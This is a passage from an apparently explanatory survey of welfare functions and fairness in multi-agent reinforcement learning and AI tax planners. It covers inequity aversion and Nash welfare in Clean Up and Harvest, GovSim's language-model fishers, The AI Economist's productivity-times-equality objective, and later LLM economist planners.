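| Inequity aversion, with look-ahead | no | 1,353 | 270 | 252 | 51% |

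Across all the settings, the agents with the highest total return collected 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The agents with the highest Nash welfare, 270, collected 1,353 apples. Their harvest was 4% smaller, but their poorest agent got 252 apples instead of 5. Each of them did about a fifth of the eating and the cleaning, while in the first group some agents ate and others cleaned.

The look-ahead adds the future return that an agent expects from another's position. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. The researchers think this is why inequity-averse agents did worse with true rewards, but did not test this directly. The look-ahead also made the best group fragile. When each agent could see only the 15 by 15 squares around itself, the same kind of agent earned nothing in Clean Up.

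In Harvest, selecting settings by Nash welfare gave a worse result. The most productive setting of inequity aversion with look-ahead yielded 271 apples and a Nash welfare of 15, and its poorest agent got almost nothing. The setting with the highest Nash welfare yielded 209 apples and a welfare of 30, about the same as selfish agents. Its agents were more equal, but none of them conserved the apples. The researchers call this the metric's failure mode.

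The function still worked as designed, since an average of 30 apples with a share for everyone has a higher geometric mean than an average of 39 that leaves someone with nothing. But a selection criterion can only rank the agents that training has produced, and no setting of this preference led to both conservation and sharing. High Nash welfare is also poor evidence that agents care about one another. The highest score in Harvest, 42, came from a control group whose agents had no information about the others and learned only from a rescaled version of their own reward.

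In the study's third game, Escape Room, agents cannot share the burden within one episode. Three of the five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The successful groups earned the maximum total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. When each agent kept a record of estimated past returns and gave less weight to its own gains while it was ahead, the total fell to about 13 and the worst-off agent's return rose from −1 to 1.3 per episode. The agents still decided independently whether to pull, so exactly three of them did so at the first step only 18% of the time.

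### When equal outcomes are the wrong target

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, object that comparing raw rewards makes sense only when the agents are alike. In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays the other prisoner, who cooperates, he gets five years and the other gets three. An inequity-averse observer comparing these sentences would see the betrayer as worse off.

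One test of the objection used a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5. Inequity aversion, which is meant to encourage cooperation, penalised the low earners for falling behind even when they behaved just like the others. The low earners eventually stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. A second method with the same aim rewards agents for keeping their own returns equal to the others' average. It led the low earners to aim their beams at the high earners, because this narrowed the gap.

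Their correction measures each agent against its own range. If $e_i$ is the agent's running total of recent rewards, the comparison uses

$$\hat e_i=\frac{e_i-e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far. They also give more influential agents a larger social weight, and let agents pass on estimates of how others are doing, so that nobody has to see everyone's rewards. With these changes, both types of agent harvested, and the low earners no longer singled out the high earners.

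The normalisation makes the comparison independent of each agent's units, a property that Nash welfare has by construction. However, the range comes from the agent's own history. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples has a very low maximum, so it can score close to 1 after eating a single apple. The measure would then wrongly indicate that an excluded agent is satisfied. The designer also has to set the social weights by hand, and Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn them.

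*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also tests unequal agents in a version of Clean Up where two of the five value an apple at 2 instead of 1. Under every preference in the study, these two ate about as many apples as the others, so their returns were about twice as high. Nash welfare would also divide a fixed number of apples equally, just as it divided the machine's hour, although no agent in the study was trained on it.

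### A mediator that chooses who leads

A designer who cannot change the agents' rewards may still be able to choose who moves first. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, self-interested agents play games in which one leads and the rest respond, and a learning mediator picks the leader at every step to maximise minimum welfare. In one game, the leader can take 7 and leave the follower 2, or choose an action that gives both 6. Over four steps, a fixed selfish leader leaves the follower with 8, while selfish leaders who alternate get 18 each. If every leader chooses the action that gives both 6, each agent gets 24. The mediator takes past returns into account, so an agent that leads fairly is more likely to lead again. On the last step, agents have no future leadership to lose, so the mediator threatens to transfer rewards between them.

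The mediator reached the highest possible minimum welfare in this game with two and four players, and came close in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Fixed leaders, alternating leaders and elected leaders all did worse. The method relies on every agent trusting the mediator and on followers responding only to their immediate reward. The experiments covered only games where leading is an advantage.

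### Agents that disagree about the welfare function

Mediators and shared training objectives require somebody to have chosen one welfare function for everybody. Stastny and colleagues studied agents without that agreement in their 2021 paper on normative disagreement in cooperative AI. Each agent cooperated as long as its partner behaved as a given welfare function required, and punished departures from it. Pairs with the same function cooperated, but pairs with different functions often failed to. On the machine from the earlier example, an agent committed to the utilitarian sum would expect A to have the whole hour, while one committed to Nash welfare would expect an even split, so each would regard the other's idea of cooperation as cheating. Agents able to switch between several norms cooperated more, but a partner can exploit an agent that gives way too easily.

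### Language models with a common fishery

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024, replaces the apple-eating agents with language models that can talk to one another. In one scenario, five fishers share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and discuss the results, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to 100 tons. If each fisher takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully each time, and over a year each catches at least 120 tons. If they empty the lake in equal shares in the first month, each gets only 20 tons, but the Gini index is zero. Most of the models tested exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did better when they had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In a 2025 successor to GovSim, where models choose whether to pay into a common fund,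 Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often cooperated less than some ordinary ones.

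## A tax planner rewarded for productivity times equality

The fishers in GovSim can discuss limits on their catch, but none of them can enforce one. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic policies, describes a planner that could enforce limits by rewarding or penalising the players. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained such a planner in a simulated economy. The workers learned to maximise their own utility while the planner learned what income tax to charge them.

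The revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates four or ten workers who move around a grid where wood and stone appear. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it 10 to 30 coins, depending on its skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to one another. Every action takes labour, and a worker's utility is a concave function of its coins, minus its total labour. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or ten tax years.

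Without taxes, the workers specialised. The two least skilled of the four, who could earn 11.3 and 13.3 coins per house, stopped building and sold wood and stone. The most skilled, who could earn 22.2 coins per house, bought these materials from them and did little but build.

At the start of each tax year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the same rates apply to all workers. At the end of the year, the workers pay their taxes and share the revenue equally. The planner sees the market prices and each worker's coins and goods, but not their skills.

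### The rescaled Gini index

The planner's main objective is productivity times equality. If $x_i$ is the number of coins worker $i$ has after tax and redistribution, the objective is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i x_i}_{\text{productivity}}\times\underbrace{\Big(1-\frac{n}{n-1}\,G(x)\Big)}_{\text{equality}}.$$

With four workers, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.75. Multiplying it by 4/3 raises this maximum to 1, so equality is exactly 0 when one worker has everything.

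This correction changes the weights in the sorted sum. Productivity times $G$ is the sum of all the gaps divided by $2n$, which is $\sum_i(2i-n-1)\,x^\uparrow_i/n$ by the formula derived for the machine. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ and subtracting from the total leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-\frac{2i-n-1}{n-1}\Big)x^\uparrow_i=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{2(n-i)}{n-1}\,x^\uparrow_i .$$

The richest worker, at $i=n$, has zero weight. With two workers, the weights are 2 and 0, so the objective is twice the minimum. For four workers, the weights compare as follows.

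| Objective | Poorest | Second | Third | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total × (1 − G) | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total × (1 − 4G/3) | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Suppose the four workers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins. The total is 1,000, equality is 0.667 and the product is 667. If the richest worker has 1,000 coins instead of 400, the total rises to 1,600 and equality falls to 0.417, but the product is still 667. The objective therefore satisfies equity but fails efficiency, as minimum welfare does. The richest worker's coins affect the objective only through the taxes it pays and the goods it buys from others.

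The objective also counts coins instead of utility. If all the workers had to work twice as hard for the same coins, their utilities would fall, but the planner's score would not change.

Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the workers' utilities with weights inversely proportional to their income. They call it utilitarian, although it is not the plain sum of utilities. If utility equaled income, this average would be the harmonic mean, which ranks outcomes as alpha-fairness with $\alpha=2$ does. But their utility function is already concave, and the extra weights can then make the average fall when a rich worker gains, so this objective also fails efficiency. For example, if utility is the square root of income, two workers with 1 and 9 coins have a weighted average of 1.20. Raising the richer one to 16 coins lowers it to 1.18, because the gain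 reduces that worker's weight.

### Two learners that disturb each other

The planner and the workers learn at the same time, using the same policy gradient method. Zheng and colleagues call this two-level learning because the workers look for their best response to the taxes, while the planner looks for the taxes that give the highest welfare when workers respond that way.

The planner and the agents each change the problem the other is trying to solve. Suppose the planner, which at first chooses at random, sets a tax rate of 90%. A house that pays 22 coins now brings its builder about 2 plus a share of the revenue, which may not be worth the labour, so the builder learns to stop. If the planner then tries a reasonable rate of 20%, it collects almost nothing because the builder has not yet learned to start again, and the planner wrongly learns that 20% is a bad rate.

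Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training in 2022:

1. For 50 million steps, the workers learned without taxes. The cost of labour rose gradually, because beginners who pay the full cost and rarely earn anything learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes then began, with a low ceiling on the rates that rose slowly. In the 2020 version, it went from 10% to 100% over 54 million steps.
3. Early in this phase, a bonus for randomness kept the planner's choices close to random, so that the workers met many different tax schedules. As the bonus shrank, the planner started to optimise.
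4. Both levels continued to learn until taxes had been in force for a billion steps.

When the bonus shrank too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Even with this staging, welfare swung widely early in training before settling.

### The baselines and the gain

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with a free market without taxes, the US federal rates of 2018, which rise from 10% to 37%, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula sets the rate at income $z$ to

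$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-g(z)}{1-g(z)+a(z)\,e}.$$

Here $g(z)$ is the average welfare weight on incomes above $z$, and $a(z)$ describes how incomes are spread around $z$. The elasticity $e$ is the percentage by which income falls when the share that workers keep falls by 1%. If $g$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1.5, the tax rate is 28% at an elasticity of 0.87 and 10% at an elasticity of 3.

Zheng and colleagues found those two elasticities. A standard regression on simulated incomes gave 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare with a value of about 3, which they used in the comparison. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the formula's assumption that workers do not affect one another's incomes. In the game, a higher tax rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins led the most skilled worker to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither was near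 that bracket.

In a simple economy where 100 workers each make one decision, the assumption holds, and the planner learned nearly the same rates as the formula. In the full game, it did better:

| Comparison | Objective | Gain over the Saez formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, 4 workers | Productivity × equality | 16% |
| 2022, 4 workers | Productivity × equality | 12% |
| 2022, 10 workers | Productivity × equality | 8.6% |
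| 2022, 4 workers | Income-weighted utility | 8% |
| 2022, 10 workers | Income-weighted utility | 2% |

The last two rows are the fairer test because the Saez formula is meant to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, not productivity times equality. Compared with the free market, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. In 2022, the learned taxes had the highest average welfare on all six maps, although on one map their lead over the US rates in productivity times equality was not statistically significant.

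### What the planner learned to charge

With four workers, the learned tax rates were highest between 39 and 160 coins of income and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The most skilled worker passed on 46% more to the others than under the baselines, and the less skilled earned 9% more from trade. The rates were similar across repeated training runs on the same map but differed between maps. Zheng and colleagues say that they cannot explain the shapes of these tax schedules intuitively, and that a simpler tax might be worth some loss of welfare.

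The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This lowers their total tax whenever rates fall at higher incomes. For example, if the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while a worker who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. Workers did this under the learned taxes and the Saez formula, but not under the US rates, which rise with income. The avoidance reduced the learned planner's revenue, but the planner still collected the most of any system. The workers could not hide income, so the simulation did not test evasion.

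### Tests with people

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues also had people play the game for money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under the four tax systems in random order. The researchers removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough, and they counted only building as labour. They used one learned schedule with two humps, which they called the Camelback, and kept its rates fixed. They also divided the income bracket cutoffs by three because people earned less than the trained agents.

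The Camelback schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on productivity times equality, and significantly better than the free market, over 51 episodes. It beat all three baselines on income-weighted utility over 60 episodes. Results varied widely, partly because some players walled others off from the wood and stone, which the trained workers did not do. The results support one fixed schedule in a game without trade, but the experiment did not test a planner that adjusts its rates as people respond.

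### Criticisms and replies

*Can AI model economic choices?*, a report from the US think tank the Brookings Institution, argues that gathering wood and stone is too simple to produce realistic behaviour, and that the workers are far more rational than people. As evidence, it cites the human players, who scored lower than the trained workers despite extra guidance. It still calls the work a compelling proof of concept. Official tax models take people's reactions from past studies, which works for small policy changes but poorly for large ones, and learned behaviour might help predict reactions to the large ones. Zheng and colleagues agree that nobody should apply their rates to a real economy, but they defend rational workers as a benchmark, arguing that taxes are a repeated, high-stakes decision.

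The workers also share one utility function, which makes the planner's task ethically easier than a government's. If workers differ only in skill and starting position, a worker with few coins has been unlucky, and a transfer compensates for that. If some cared more about free time, the same objective would move coins from people who work long hours to equally skilled people who chose to work less. Zheng and colleagues reply that their planner doesn't need to know anyone's utility function. It can therefore learn in a more varied population, but that doesn't make coins the right thing to equalise.

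Another objection, noted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that workers can respond only through the simulated actions. The ranking did change with the welfare function in the 2022 results, where the Saez formula always beat the US rates on income-weighted utility but often lost to them on the product. Zheng and colleagues answer that the designer is free to choose any objective, and they trained planners for two objectives. This doesn't help her choose, and she must notice for herself properties such as the zero weight on the richest worker, which is hard to see in a formula written as a product.

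### Later planners and their welfare functions

Later work has kept the two-level setup but rarely used the same objective. In *ADAGE* (2025), a government learns income and asset taxes that maximise households' lifetime welfare, without a separate term for equality. Welfare rose well above its free-market level, mostly because households worked less, and equality improved as a side effect. Under an objective that included only coins, the extra leisure would have counted as a loss.

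Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, study a planner that does not know the workers' skills. The planner infers each worker's hidden traits from that worker's behaviour and trains on a learned model of how the workers respond, so it needs fewer trials in the economy itself. Their general objective is the sum of the workers' returns, but they evaluate their tax experiment on equality, productivity and the product of the two.

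Other planners use language models in place of the trained networks. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers whose incomes and backgrounds follow US census data. One worker, for example, is an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. A language model decides how many hours each worker works, and another proposes tax rates after seeing how earlier ones turned out. Here too, the planner did better when it changed rates less often. It reached 62% of the best welfare with a tax year of 8 steps and 90% with 128 steps, which gave the workers time to adjust.

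Its objective is $\sum_i u_i/z_i$, where $z_i$ is income before tax. The weights don't add up to 1, so the score can fall when everybody gets richer. If utility grows as the square root of income, quadrupling all incomes halves the score. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiments, so the planner's gains probably came from redistribution and not from this flaw. The planner scored 93% above the US rates. A Saez-style schedule, found by searching around the planner's solution, scored 114% above the US rates, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the planner improves on Saez.

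Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three, two workers kept voting for each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) leave the objective most open in *TaxAgent*. They give a language model the incomes and wealth of 50 simulated households, along with past productivity and equality figures, and ask it for the tax rates that would build the best society. They then score the result on productivity times equality. After about 40 simulated months, the planner pulled ahead of the Saez formula and the US rates.

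Their formula for equality is $(1-G)\,(n-1)/n$, which seems to invert the 2020 correction. Perfect equality among 50 households then scores 0.98 instead of 1. The apparent slip is useful because it makes the product 49 times ordinary Gini welfare, so the richest household's gains count again. The free market had the lowest productivity in this simulation but always had the highest in Zheng and colleagues' game. Whether equality reduces productivity therefore depends on how the simulated economy works.

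*Economic World Model* (2026) uses gross domestic product alone as its objective, so equality has no weight. A language model that tested its tax policies in a simulator before choosing scored about 6% higher than one that chose directly. In a simulated epidemic, it limited the fall in output to 10.4%, compared with 11.7%.

Whatever the welfare function, language-model workers may also behave unlike people, and differently from one model to the next. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a Nepalese town with 100 such agents and no planner. When they gave 20 random agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents spent 3% to 4% of it, while human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured. Redistributed taxes would do little for demand in such a town, and a planner could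 learn different tax rates for each model. Wang and colleagues tried other language models only for the planner.
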